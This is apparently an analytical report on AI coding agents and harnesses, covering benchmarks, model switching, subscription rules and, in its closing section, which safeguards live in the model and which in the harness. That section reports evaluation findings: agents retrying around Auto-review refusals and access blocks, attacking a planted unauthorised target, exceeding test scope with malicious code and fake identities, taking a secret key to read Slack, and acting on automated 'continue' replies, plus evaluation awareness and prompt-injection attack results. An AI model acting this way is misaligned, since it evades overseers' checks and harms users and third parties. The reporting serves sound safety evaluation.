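The absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged. The defects may therefore explain much of the gap between Gemini's 75.3% in Kilo and the roughly 90% that Google reported on version 2.1.

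Kilo's benchmark also tests its own router. A setting called Auto Efficient completed 46.7% of the tasks at $19.60 per run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on its own completed 75.3% at $2.58. Kilo compared Auto Efficient with Opus 4.8, so the test probably predates the DeepSeek model, and the router may choose better now. Even so, an orchestration layer's performance depends on how current its information about the models is, and a user who picked one good, cheap model by hand could have done much better than this router.

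### A year from alpha to the September models

Kilo invited users to test an alpha version of its JetBrains plugin in September 2025 (*JetBrains Plugin, Faster Autocomplete, and Provider Updates*), then launched it publicly. That first plugin displayed most of the VS Code interface inside a JetBrains panel, and Kilo later admitted that scrolling and file navigation never felt right.

Early in 2026 Kilo released a rebuilt command-line program that worked with more than 500 models. It then spent about two months rewriting the JetBrains plugin in Kotlin, using JetBrains' own interface components, and the new version was generally available by late July. Users could already choose from more than 500 models, use their own keys or run a local model, but some features of the VS Code extension were still missing. Kilo did not list the Agent Manager among the features of the first native release,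 so it presumably came later.

The separation that commentators noticed in September therefore existed in the product before Gemini 3.8 Flash or Astra came out. The clearest change that month was in the models Kilo offered. Its record for Astra was created on 4 September, one day after OpenAI's announcement, although the record does not prove that every user could run the model that day. Kilo also offers Gemini 3.8 Flash at Google's introductory price, but that listing has no date.

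Kilo was not unusually quick to add Astra. GitHub (2026) also made the model available in Copilot on 4 September, for subscribers to its more expensive plans and for business customers.

### The argument from the plugin

The commentators argue that strong models now arrive close together, are designed for the same work, and can all be offered in one tool, so a developer's lasting choice is the tool, and the model can be changed as needed. VentureBeat made a similar point early in 2026, when it described Kilo as "unbundling the engineering stack" by separating the agent's interface from the model and the model from the editor.

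The premise about timing is largely right. Google and OpenAI announced their models a day apart, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra. In July, Kilo added models from Meta, Moonshot and KwaiPilot in a single announcement and wrote that the landscape "is converging". The five models in the KiloBench table score within four points of each other. But Astra led Gemini by 39 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so models released together can still differ greatly on hard tasks.

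Although the companies are aiming at the same work, their models succeed at different tasks. In a comparison that included MiniMax M2.7, Kilo found that each model solved some tasks that none of the others could. Choosing the best model for every task would have solved 67% of them, compared with about 49% for the best single model. Kilo concluded that the models are "complementary, not interchangeable". Part of the gain from switching models would come from luck, since even repeated runs of one model solve slightly different tasks. Nobody can pick the right model every time without knowing the results in advance, either. But if even some of the gain is real, it is a reason to want a tool with several models and to treat the choice among them as important.

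A tool can offer every model only if the companies that make the models allow it. Agent Community's *Capability Peaks, Infrastructure Builds* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, a competing code editor, after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor's users could still use OpenAI's models in many parts of the product with their own API keys. Kilo also supports users' own keys, so it has similar protection if it loses a supplier, as long as the supplier keeps selling API access to Kilo's users.

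Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because if every tool offers every model, developers can replace the tool too. GitHub (2026) let users of Copilot's JetBrains plugin connect their own models through custom endpoints in July and added local models through Ollama in August. DevoxxGenie, another open-source JetBrains plugin, put five model-routing services in one settings tab in November (stephanj, 2026, *DevoxxGenie 1.18.0*). JetBrains itself lets users swap whole agents, including Claude Code and Codex, inside its editors.

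JetBrains connects agents to its editors through a common protocol called ACP. Kilo decided not to rely on it because, it says, agents connected through ACP share a standard interface, and Kilo needed its own to show model choices, prices, usage and controls. That is a reasonable product decision, and it also keeps Kilo from looking like just another agent in JetBrains' list.

Leaving Kilo should nevertheless be fairly easy for an individual developer. Its extensions are open source, the developer's code stays in an ordinary Git project, and the harness reads OpenCode's configuration files. Companies that use Kilo's central billing, access controls and audit logs would have more to replace. Kilo's history also gives little evidence that its tools last, since it rebuilt both the command-line program and the JetBrains plugin within a year of the alpha.

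Agent Community drew the opposite conclusion from Astra's release, arguing that orchestration was becoming a capability of the model. Its newsletter cites a test by Ethan Mollick, who gave Astra a loosely defined job in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Without being told to, Astra created one agent for historical research and another to criticise the images. If models do more of this themselves, customers will have less reason to buy a tool that only divides up work.

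But coding may be one of the harder areas for a model to replace the harness. The newsletter also describes HarnessDev, a ByteDance study in which models built their own harnesses from a nearly empty environment. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 67.8, compared with 86.2 for the human-built reference. The self-built harnesses matched or beat the reference on writing and machine-learning experiments but did worse on code and search. So a company like Kilo could still add something on coding jobs, at least with models of that generation.

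### Who gains from easy switching

Kilo has a commercial interest in the claim. It says it passes on providers' token prices without a markup, so it needs customers to value something besides the tokens, such as its team controls. It also sells monthly credit plans, and it argues on its website that platforms beat tools from a single provider. Its plugin is good evidence that a company can sell a harness without making a model, but it cannot show how many developers want one or whether most other harnesses will work the same way.

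Separation can matter even if most developers never switch, because a model company has to compete for every customer who could leave. When Gemini's introductory price ends on 1 January 2027, a KiloBench run with the same token use will cost about $225, compared with $107 on Astra at its September price and $2.58 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kilo lists a later snapshot of the DeepSeek model at six times the input price. Even if the whole bill rose sixfold, a run would cost about $15. A Kilo user can try the DeepSeek model without installing another tool, which gives Google a reason to lower Gemini's price or make it use fewer tokens.

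This pressure is strongest at the start of a routine job with good automatic tests. It is weaker in the middle of a long session, because the new model has to take over the history, and on difficult jobs that the cheaper model usually fails. Kilo is under pressure too, because its users can switch to Copilot or OpenCode and use their own API keys there.

Suppliers can also respond by making a model's price depend on the tool. JetBrains' *Get Gemini 3.8 Flash With 75% Off* (2026) advertised a limited-time discount on using the model in Junie, the company's own coding agent. With such offers, a developer may be free to use the same model in Kilo but have a financial reason to use it elsewhere.

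## What developers use and what companies are building

People who use multi-model tools such as Kilo change models often, sometimes within weeks. But the coding agents that gained the most users in the first half of 2026 were Claude Code and Codex. Both come from companies that make models, and both are available by subscription, which can cost a heavy user much less than paying for tokens in an independent tool.

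### Switching inside multi-model tools

Kilo's *AI Provider Token Race* shows how many tokens Kilo's users send to each company's models. In the week of 30 June 2025, Google's and Anthropic's models processed almost 99% of the 59.8 billion tokens. In the week of 9 November 2026, the total was about 18 trillion, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, processed 65.7% of it. Between those dates, xAI's models processed more tokens than any other company's for 22 weeks in a row.

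Some of the changes were fast. StepFun released Step 5 Preview on 8 October, and usage rose to 1.52 trillion tokens the following week. In the week of 9 November, StepFun's open-weight models combined processed 52.9 billion tokens, a drop of more than 95%. Kilo gives no reason, though the end of a free preview would explain the drop.

Price matters to many of these users. *Kilo Code*, a copy of OpenRouter's usage page for the tool, ranks the models that Kilo users ran most in one month of autumn 2026. Kilo offered free versions of the top four, which processed more than three-quarters of the top ten's tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked second, although it completed only 19.1% of KiloBench, compared with 79.3% for Astra. Users who move between free models are switching, but that is weak evidence about whether a paying customer would replace Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

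Usage also differs by type of work. On 23 November, Kilo listed GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, at 22.2% of usage in code review but 1.1% in debugging. OpenAI's newest Astra model had 2.8% of code review usage. A model listed as "beam-free" had 3.0% of usage in code review and 21.9% in debugging. Users may be choosing different models for different jobs, or the differences may come from Kilo's default settings.

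OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one API, has data from a wider range of tools. Its *AI Model Rankings* put Gemini 3.8 Flash tenth on 15 September, with 2.43 trillion tokens, and Astra outside the top ten. Neither model had been in the top ten on 9 September. But counting tokens favours cheap models. At list prices and the same mix of input and output, Astra would have needed only about 190 billion tokens to bring in as much money as Gemini did. The same ranking had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in fifth place five days after its release, so a cheap new model can attract a lot of traffic in less than a week.

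Users also leave quickly. Tunguz (2025), an investor, reported from OpenRouter's 2025 data that most models lost 60% to 70% of their users within a month. Some of those users presumably only meant to try the model.

All these figures have a selection problem, because people who like to switch models are more likely to choose a tool that lets them. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers like switching. If 15 of those 20 choose a multi-model tool, and only five of the other 80 do, three-quarters of the tool's users like switching, compared with a fifth of all developers. The tool's records would show frequent switching even if the tool had changed nobody's habits. OpenRouter also warns that its rankings leave out usage on the model companies' own APIs.

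### Several models or several tools

Surveys can reach developers who don't use Kilo or OpenRouter. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI* reports on 1,053 responses collected with two partners between 16 May and 15 June 2026. Of the respondents, 81% used more than one model, with 44% choosing by type of task, 26% running several and comparing the outputs, and 11% choosing by cost. Only 13% used a single model. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), an account of the same survey, gives 87% instead of 81%, probably because it includes the 6% who answered "other".

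This sample has its own selection problem, since founders, chief technology officers and AI engineers made up 42% of it. These people build products with AI and may use one model in a product and another to write its code. Vercel, one of the partners, sells a gateway to many models.

The newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* instead surveyed more than 900 developers about the tools they use. Chris (2026), in *We're All Juggling 4 AI Tools Now and Pretending That's Normal*, reports that 70% used two to four AI tools and another 15% used five or more. This doesn't necessarily show that models are separating from the software that runs them, because a developer who uses both Claude Code and Codex is still using each company's model in that company's own harness.

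The largest survey, JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), suggests that this kind of use is common. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and weighted the results by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products. The table shows the share of developers who used each tool at work.

| Tool | Maker | Earlier share | May–July 2026 |
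|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 18% in January 2026 | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub (Microsoft) | 29% a year earlier | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 3% in January 2026 | 16% |
| Cursor | Anysphere | 18% in January 2026 | 12% |
| OpenCode | Open-source project | not given | 7% |
| Antigravity | Google | about the same in January 2026 | 6% |

Copilot and Cursor both offer models from several companies, and both lost ground while Claude Code and Codex grew. Claude Code was the most-used AI coding tool for 31% of all developers, or about four in five of those who used it. Many developers may therefore have several tools installed and do most of their work in one.

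The survey ended before Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra came out, so it cannot show how either release affected the use of Antigravity or Codex. Its estimates of overall use are also uncertain. JetBrains found that 68% of developers used coding agents daily, while Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) put daily use of agents at work at 37% in April. Different samples and questions can produce a gap that large, so the changes between JetBrains's surveys are probably more reliable than the percentages themselves.

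Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) gives a rough check from public code by counting pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that carry an agent's mark on GitHub. In the week of 23 November, it counted 1.9 million from Claude Code, 286,000 from Codex, 107,000 from Cursor and 14,774 from Devin. These figures exaggerate Claude Code's lead, because Claude Code marks its work by default, whereas most work in Cursor's editor appears under the developer's own name. Some of the counts are also plainly wrong. The count for Google's Jules agent fell from 27,021 in a week of late October, according to Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, to nine in the November week.

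### Whole agents in one editor

On 22 September, JetBrains (2026) introduced Air, a set of products for running, reviewing and managing coding agents inside and outside its editors. A developer can start Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's agent or JetBrains' own Junie in the same window and compare the changes they make. Local sessions don't require a JetBrains AI subscription, because the developer can sign in with an existing plan from the agent's maker. JetBrains charges for running agents in the cloud and sells cost controls and governance to organisations.

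Air connects to many of these agents through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a public set of rules for messages between an editor and an agent. Linking each of five editors to each of 20 agents would take 100 separate connections, but a common protocol requires only 25 implementations, one per program.

If the developer with the hotel's faulty night count gives the job to Codex, the exchange goes roughly as follows.

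1. The editor starts the agent as a separate program on the same computer. Nuri explains that the two then pass messages through the program's ordinary text input and output. Claude Code and Codex don't use ACP directly, so an adapter translates for them.
2. The editor sends a message called "initialize", and the two programs settle which version of the protocol and which optional features they both support. If the agent requires a login, the user signs in at this stage.
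3. The editor opens a new session, or reloads an old one if the agent allows it. It can also give the agent a list of outside tools to connect to.
4. The editor sends the guest's complaint in a "session/prompt" message. While the agent works, it sends back progress updates, which need no reply, according to Agent Client Protocol's *Communication Model*.
5. The agent may ask the editor to read or write a file, run a command in the terminal, or get the user's permission. The editor could show the change to the table of month lengths at this point and wait for approval.
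6. The turn ends when the agent answers the original prompt message and gives a reason for stopping, as ACP Wiki describes. The developer can then review the changes or send another prompt.

Codex itself sends the requests to OpenAI's model, so the editor doesn't need code for OpenAI's API. The developer can give the next job to Claude Code, and JetBrains doesn't have to write code for Anthropic's API either.

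Air therefore lets developers switch between whole agents, each with its own harness, whereas Kilo lets them switch models inside one harness. A developer who moves from Codex to Claude Code in Air changes the model, standing instructions, tools and memory management. This avoids the bad pairings of model and harness that Liu and Han found, because each company has tested its own combination. But it leaves each model company in control of its harness, and a customer who likes Claude Code's tools and Astra's reasoning can't combine them just by choosing from Air's list of agents.

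When a developer switches agents, the project's files carry over but the earlier agent's reasoning generally does not, so JetBrains suggests switching between tasks. Agents from different companies already build on each other's work on GitHub. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* examined 519 fixes by CodeRabbit, a code-review agent, and traced 81 of them to changes that credited another agent, such as Claude Code or Codex.

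### Independent toolmakers

Cognition's use of Astra in Devin is separation in the stronger sense, because one company's model runs in another company's harness. In OpenAI's launch post, a Cognition executive said that Astra improved Devin's software testing "right out of the box", with clearer reports and videos that were easier to follow. That suggests Cognition got some benefit with little adjustment, although OpenAI chose the quotation and the executive gave no figures.

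Toolmakers can build large businesses on other companies' models. Amplifying lists annual revenue run rates of $492 million for Devin in May and $4 billion for Cursor in June, compared with more than $2.5 billion for Claude Code in February. The figures are from different months, so they don't establish a ranking.

Investors and buyers also see value in software that sits between customers and models. Anaconda, which distributes Python software to companies, bought Kilo on 15 July, according to Amplifying's *Kilo Code*. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* says Stripe was reportedly in talks to buy OpenRouter for about $10 billion. OpenRouter charges a fee of about 5%, so Sacra's estimate of $140 million in annual revenue implies that customers spend roughly $2.8 billion a year on models through it.

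Cursor's maker, by contrast, was the best-known independent toolmaker until SpaceX, which also develops models, bought it. After the purchase, OpenAI decided to stop supplying the toolmaker.

### What a subscription pays for

A model company can favour its own harness while keeping its model on the API by selling a monthly plan that works in its own tool at a price well below the API rate. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) estimated that tokens cost Claude subscribers about a tenth of the API price. At that ratio, a developer whose monthly tokens would cost $1,000 through the API pays about $100 on a subscription, so an independent tool that has to use the API would need to be worth about $900 more a month to that developer.

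Anthropic changed its rules on this several times in 2026. In February it revised its documentation to say that it "does not permit third-party developers to offer Claude.ai login" or to send requests through users' consumer plans, according to Engineer's Codex. After complaints, Anthropic said nothing was changing.

On 4 April, Anthropic stopped covering third-party tools under Claude Pro and Max subscriptions. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not built subscriptions for the way people use those tools, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. The reason is plausible, since an agent that runs all night can use far more tokens than someone typing, and a harness that handles caching badly costs more to serve. But a limit on total use would have dealt with heavy users in any harness, and Anthropic's rule applied only to other companies' tools.

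On 13 May, Anthropic partly reversed the ban. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reports that subscribers were to receive separate credits for automated use, including use in other companies' agents. The credits ranged from $20 to $200 a month, with usage charged at full API prices, while the subscription still covered ordinary use of Claude Code. Kilo recorded a cost of $0.97 per benchmark task for Claude Opus 4.8, so $200 a month would pay for about seven such tasks a day.

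That plan never took effect. On 15 June, the day it was due to start, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* announced that the company had paused it and that use in third-party apps would still count against normal subscription limits. On 7 October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. But its *Legal and compliance* terms still reserve subscription sign-in for people who bought a plan and say the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

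These rules are probably why developers who want to use a Claude plan in Air have to sign in through Claude Code's own terminal or a full-screen tab. Anthropic's program then handles the login instead of JetBrains.

OpenAI was more permissive. TBPN Digest reported in February that OpenAI still let people use its subscriptions in third-party agents, and JetBrains lets users run Codex in its editors with a ChatGPT plan. OpenAI included Astra in existing subscription allowances at launch, so a ChatGPT subscriber could use it in Codex without paying per token, while someone using an API key in Kilo paid $10 per million input tokens.

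Meta has gone further than either company. Amplifying reports that Meta sells its Wonder model through an API at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, but offers a stronger model, Wonder Full, only to subscribers of its own coding agent, Muse Code. If OpenAI and Google did the same with their best models, Kilo could still offer a long list of models, but not the most capable ones.

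### Toolmakers with models, model companies with tools

Toolmakers can protect themselves against such restrictions by training their own models. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, DeepLearning.AI's review of coding agents in 2025, says that smaller competitors had already begun developing models to keep up with the large companies. JetBrains now has Mellum2.1, a small model for exploring a codebase, making edits and checking fixes. It has 12 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion at a time, and customers run it on their own hardware.

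A model of that size is unlikely to replace Astra on a difficult job, but it could search the hotel's code and run routine checks while a more expensive model works out the date rule. JetBrains would then buy fewer tokens from other companies and have an alternative if a supplier raised its prices. It would also have a reason to tune its harness to its own model, as OpenAI does with Codex.

More model companies are also building harnesses. Amplifying lists coding agents from Meta, Mistral and Z.ai, and OpenRouter's ranking of apps includes a new one from DeepSeek. One reason to build a harness is that it gives the company direct access to its most valuable customers, as Claude Code does for Anthropic. According to Amplifying's summary of Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, the top 5% of enterprise users who had Claude Code spent about 20 times as much in the third quarter as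 the average enterprise user who did not. Claude Code didn't necessarily cause all that spending, since heavy users are probably more likely to adopt it.

Even these harnesses are not completely closed. In the ranking for 15 September, Claude Code sent 791 billion tokens through OpenRouter, more than Kilo's 483 billion, and Codex sent 297 billion. The ranking doesn't break those totals down by model. But Liu and Han ran DeepSeek and Qwen models in Claude Code, so some users could also be pairing one model company's harness with another's cheaper model.

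### Competition, bundling or control

Competition among models can explain why multi-model tools exist. If the best or cheapest model changes every few weeks, customers lose money by committing to one. The rapid changes on Kilo and OpenRouter fit this explanation, and Sacra reports that model routing is becoming a standard feature as developers move easier jobs to cheaper open models. Competition doesn't explain as well why Cursor and Copilot lost users in a year when the leading model kept changing.

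Bundling may explain that loss, though the evidence is mixed here too. A company that makes both a model and a harness can discount them together and design one around the other, which an independent toolmaker can't easily match. But Codex grew about fivefold while OpenAI, at least in February, was leaving its subscriptions open to other tools, so OpenAI apparently didn't need restrictions to win users. Google also owns both its model and its harness, yet Antigravity stayed at 6% even as the share of developers who had heard of it rose from 29% to 47%. Developers may simply have preferred Claude Code, regardless of price.

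Large customers may care more about controlling spending and access in one place than about the model or the harness. COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot* breaks down *The Pragmatic Engineer*'s results by company size. At small startups, 75% of respondents used Claude Code, while at companies with more than 10,000 employees Copilot was more common, at 56%. COR Summit attributes Copilot's lead at large companies to existing contracts and purchasing procedures. In Notion's survey, more than half of respondents said their organisation was standardising on fewer AI tools to at least some extent, and 40% said cost regularly affected how ambitiously they used AI. Air's spending and access controls are aimed at such organisations.

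A company that wants fewer tools but more models can get both from one multi-model tool. Notion's respondents seem to treat the layers differently. They most often bought the service that runs the model, and most often built prompt management and agent orchestration themselves. This is a form of commercial separation in which the customer, rather than a company like Kilo, makes the software around the model.

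Anthropic's ban in April could help show whether developers used Claude Code because of bundling or because they preferred it. If the subscription discount kept them there, Claude's share of use in OpenCode and similar tools should have fallen after 4 April and recovered when Anthropic relented, with no such dip in OpenAI's share. If developers preferred Claude Code for its quality, the ban should have made little difference. Testing this requires weekly figures for each model within each tool, including subscription use, which doesn't pass through OpenRouter.

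Gemini 3.8 Flash's introductory price ends on 1 January 2027, which will provide a test of competition. Customers who pay by the token should start to leave within weeks, while subscribers who use Gemini in Antigravity may not notice the change. Newer Gemini models will have taken some of the traffic by then, so comparing these two groups will be more useful than comparing December with January.

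Company records would be the best evidence on control. If large organisations buy Air or Copilot but approve only one supplier's models, they are paying for management rather than choice. If they approve several suppliers and their developers change models when prices or scores change, competition matters to them as well. JetBrains and GitHub could publish how many suppliers each customer approves and how often its developers switch models, without naming any customer.

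## Which safeguards are in the model and which are in the software around it

A coding agent may work for hours before anyone looks at its work, so its user depends on safeguards that don't need a person watching. Some are part of the model, some run on the provider's servers, and some exist only in the provider's own product. A developer who moves Astra from Codex to Kilo keeps the model's training and most of OpenAI's monitoring, but loses Codex's check on risky commands. OpenAI's tests suggest that losing such a check would matter much more with GPT-5.6 Sol than with Astra.

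### Where each safeguard operates

Suppose the developer who fixed the hotel's night count now asks the agent to correct the bills of guests who paid too little. The agent writes a script and requests a command that would run it on the live booking database, although the developer meant the script to run on a test copy.

Astra may avoid the mistake by itself, because OpenAI trained it to take care with consequential actions. If it doesn't, a Codex feature called Auto-review may catch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a second model checks certain commands before they run outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent can work freely. If it flags a command as unsafe, Codex blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar.

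OpenAI also runs a misalignment monitor on its servers. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user asked, and can pause or end the task. It runs alongside the agent without delaying each command, so some harm may happen before it reacts.

Another company's harness does not have Auto-review. Kilo's JetBrains plugin asks for permission by default, so the developer would have a chance to notice the wrong database. But if the developer had turned those requests off, the command would run, and OpenAI's monitor might not end the conversation until after the bills had changed.

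| Safeguard | Where it operates | In another company's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's refusal of advanced exploit work | Model training | Remains |
| Resistance to prompt injection, both models | Mainly model training | Remains, at least in part |
| Astra's acceptance of a blocked command | Model training | Remains, but the harness has to do the blocking |
| Filters for cyber and biological misuse of Astra | OpenAI's servers | Remain |
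| Misalignment monitoring of Astra | OpenAI's servers | Remains, with gaps that depend on the connection |
| Looser cyber limits for approved users | Provider's access programme | Depend on the customer's approval |
| Auto-review and confirmation policy | OpenAI's products | Absent unless the toolmaker builds its own |
| Reviewing and resuming a paused task | ChatGPT and Codex | Absent |
| Extra injection defences in Workspace and the Gemini app | Google's products | Absent unless the toolmaker builds its own |

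### Cyber ability and restricted access

Both companies limited their models' most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold in the company's framework for severe risks. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

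To test this, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it run up to 64 subagents in Codex. Experts supervised the work for safety but contributed no ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences in the targets and the time allowed may explain why Astra succeeded in OpenAI's test but not against Irregular's hardened targets. Even so, Irregular's result suggests that Astra doesn't routinely break into the best-protected systems.

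OpenAI wanted to prevent both attacks by malicious users and attacks that the model makes without authorisation. The second kind had already happened in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, when agents working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, broke into another company's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards to improve security.

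Part of the protection against malicious users comes from Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59.0% for Sol. OpenAI ran this test without its production filters, so the result should hold in any harness. The filters on OpenAI's servers are meant to catch some of the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

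Standard Astra also refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of such tasks in OpenAI's tests. With Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders, it completed 92%. A better harness therefore isn't enough for a toolmaker to build a full security-testing product on Astra, because OpenAI has to approve the users.

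Google released two versions of its model. Gemini 3.8 Flash has safeguards against offensive cyber use, while Flash Cyber has looser ones. Google offers Flash Cyber through its Fairwind Program to government authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers. Flash Cyber's ability to find vulnerabilities quickly would also be valuable to an attacker. One of Google's security teams used it to find a critical vulnerability in under two hours, where such research usually takes months.

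Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical levels of dangerous capability in areas including cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical and biological weapons. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the older model's safety and performance card, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is an early warning, but not the critical level. Google's card for 3.8 Flash concludes that the new model is also unlikely to reach any critical level, because Google's assessments found no material increase in the relevant abilities.

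That is a little surprising, since Google credited intensive cybersecurity training with improving the new model's coding. Google may have put more effort into finding and fixing flaws than into exploiting them. But outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

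The two companies' verdicts are also hard to compare because their thresholds measure different things. In an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes estimating how much a model could reduce the cost of a major cyberattack, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns what a model can do largely by itself.

### How much Auto-review adds

OpenAI measured the effect of Auto-review on computer tasks chosen because they tend to make agents misbehave. Without Auto-review, Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases and Sol in 22.0%. With it, the rates were 1.8% and 4.3%. The system card reports a similar comparison for OpenAI's confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when the agent must ask the user before acting. In those tests, agents used email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions,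 but each had a safe solution.

| Test and protection | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks, without Auto-review | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Computer tasks, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Reduction | 80% | 25% |
| Workplace tests, without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace tests, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Reduction | 57% | 12% |

In 1,000 computer tasks like these, Auto-review would prevent about 177 bad outcomes with Sol and six with Astra, so a toolmaker who leaves it out takes a much larger risk with Sol. Astra without Auto-review also did better than Sol with it, so choosing Astra helped more than adding Auto-review to Sol.

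How much Auto-review helps depends heavily on the model. Splitting the four Auto-review rates the same way as the coding experiments gives an interaction between model and harness of about 4.3 points, almost as large as the harness effect of 4.6. This is partly because Astra's bad-outcome rate was already so low that no check could reduce it by much. Still, a toolmaker can't assume that a harness that is safe enough with one model will be safe enough with the next. Without Auto-review, Claude Fable 5.1 had a bad-outcome rate of 9.5%, about four times Astra's. OpenAI published no figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

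The size of the Auto-review effect is uncertain. OpenAI used a simple research harness for the comparison between companies, and it notes that Codex's more complex setup can produce different error rates. It doesn't say whether both sets of Auto-review results came from the same harness, so other parts of Codex may have contributed to the improvement. Astra's 0.6-point reduction could also be chance unless the benchmark is very large. Sol's drop is too large to be chance, and the workplace tests show the same pattern.

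The workplace results also suggest why the extra protection did less for Astra. Even without the confirmation policy, Astra took no destructive actions and never weakened security settings. Most of its failures were unauthorised transactions and data leaks. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. An agent that doesn't realise it is leaking data has no reason to ask for confirmation. Toolmakers could probably prevent more of these leaks by limiting what the agent can read and where it can send data.

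### Whether the agent accepts a limit

A check like Auto-review works best if the agent accepts its decisions. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after Auto-review had refused a request. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts, mostly by trying a similar command again, while Astra never did. In a related test, the working environment blocked the agent, for example with an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote both tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

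OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. Without production safeguards, Sol attacked the planted target in about half of the attempts, though the rate varied somewhat between versions of the test. Astra never attacked it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra went beyond the intended scope of the test in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions across the evaluation included contributing malicious code to a simulated open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the developers. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra went beyond the scope in only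 2 of 500 runs.

A change of wording cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. Whoever writes a harness's standing instructions controls that wording, so some of Astra's good behaviour depends on the toolmaker stating clearly what is off limits. The institute also found that Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. If a harness automatically answers every question with "continue", the agent could therefore treat that reply as consent.

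For ordinary coding, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate is about one in 1,600, so a single developer would rarely see a case, but a company that runs thousands of jobs a day would see them often. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications for a user when it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys. A toolmaker can reduce this risk by keeping passwords and keys where the agent can't reach them.

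If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, all these results could make it look safer than it is. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at its second-highest effort level. Apollo therefore didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as strong evidence about Astra's alignment. This problem affects the comparison between the two wordings in the UK test somewhat less, because Astra could suspect a simulation in both.

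### Prompt injection

An attacker can also make an agent do harm by hiding commands in material it will read, such as an email, a document or a code repository. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this technique, called indirect prompt injection, in a public competition. The hotel guest's complaint might end with an instruction for the coding assistant to copy the database password into a public file. The developer wants the agent to read the complaint without following that instruction. The model receives both the developer's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and has to recognise which one has authority.

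Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, organised a competition in which participants tried to take control of an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model resisted every attack.

Gray Swan later tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions, covering coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. But a few weak scenarios probably account for many of the successes, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

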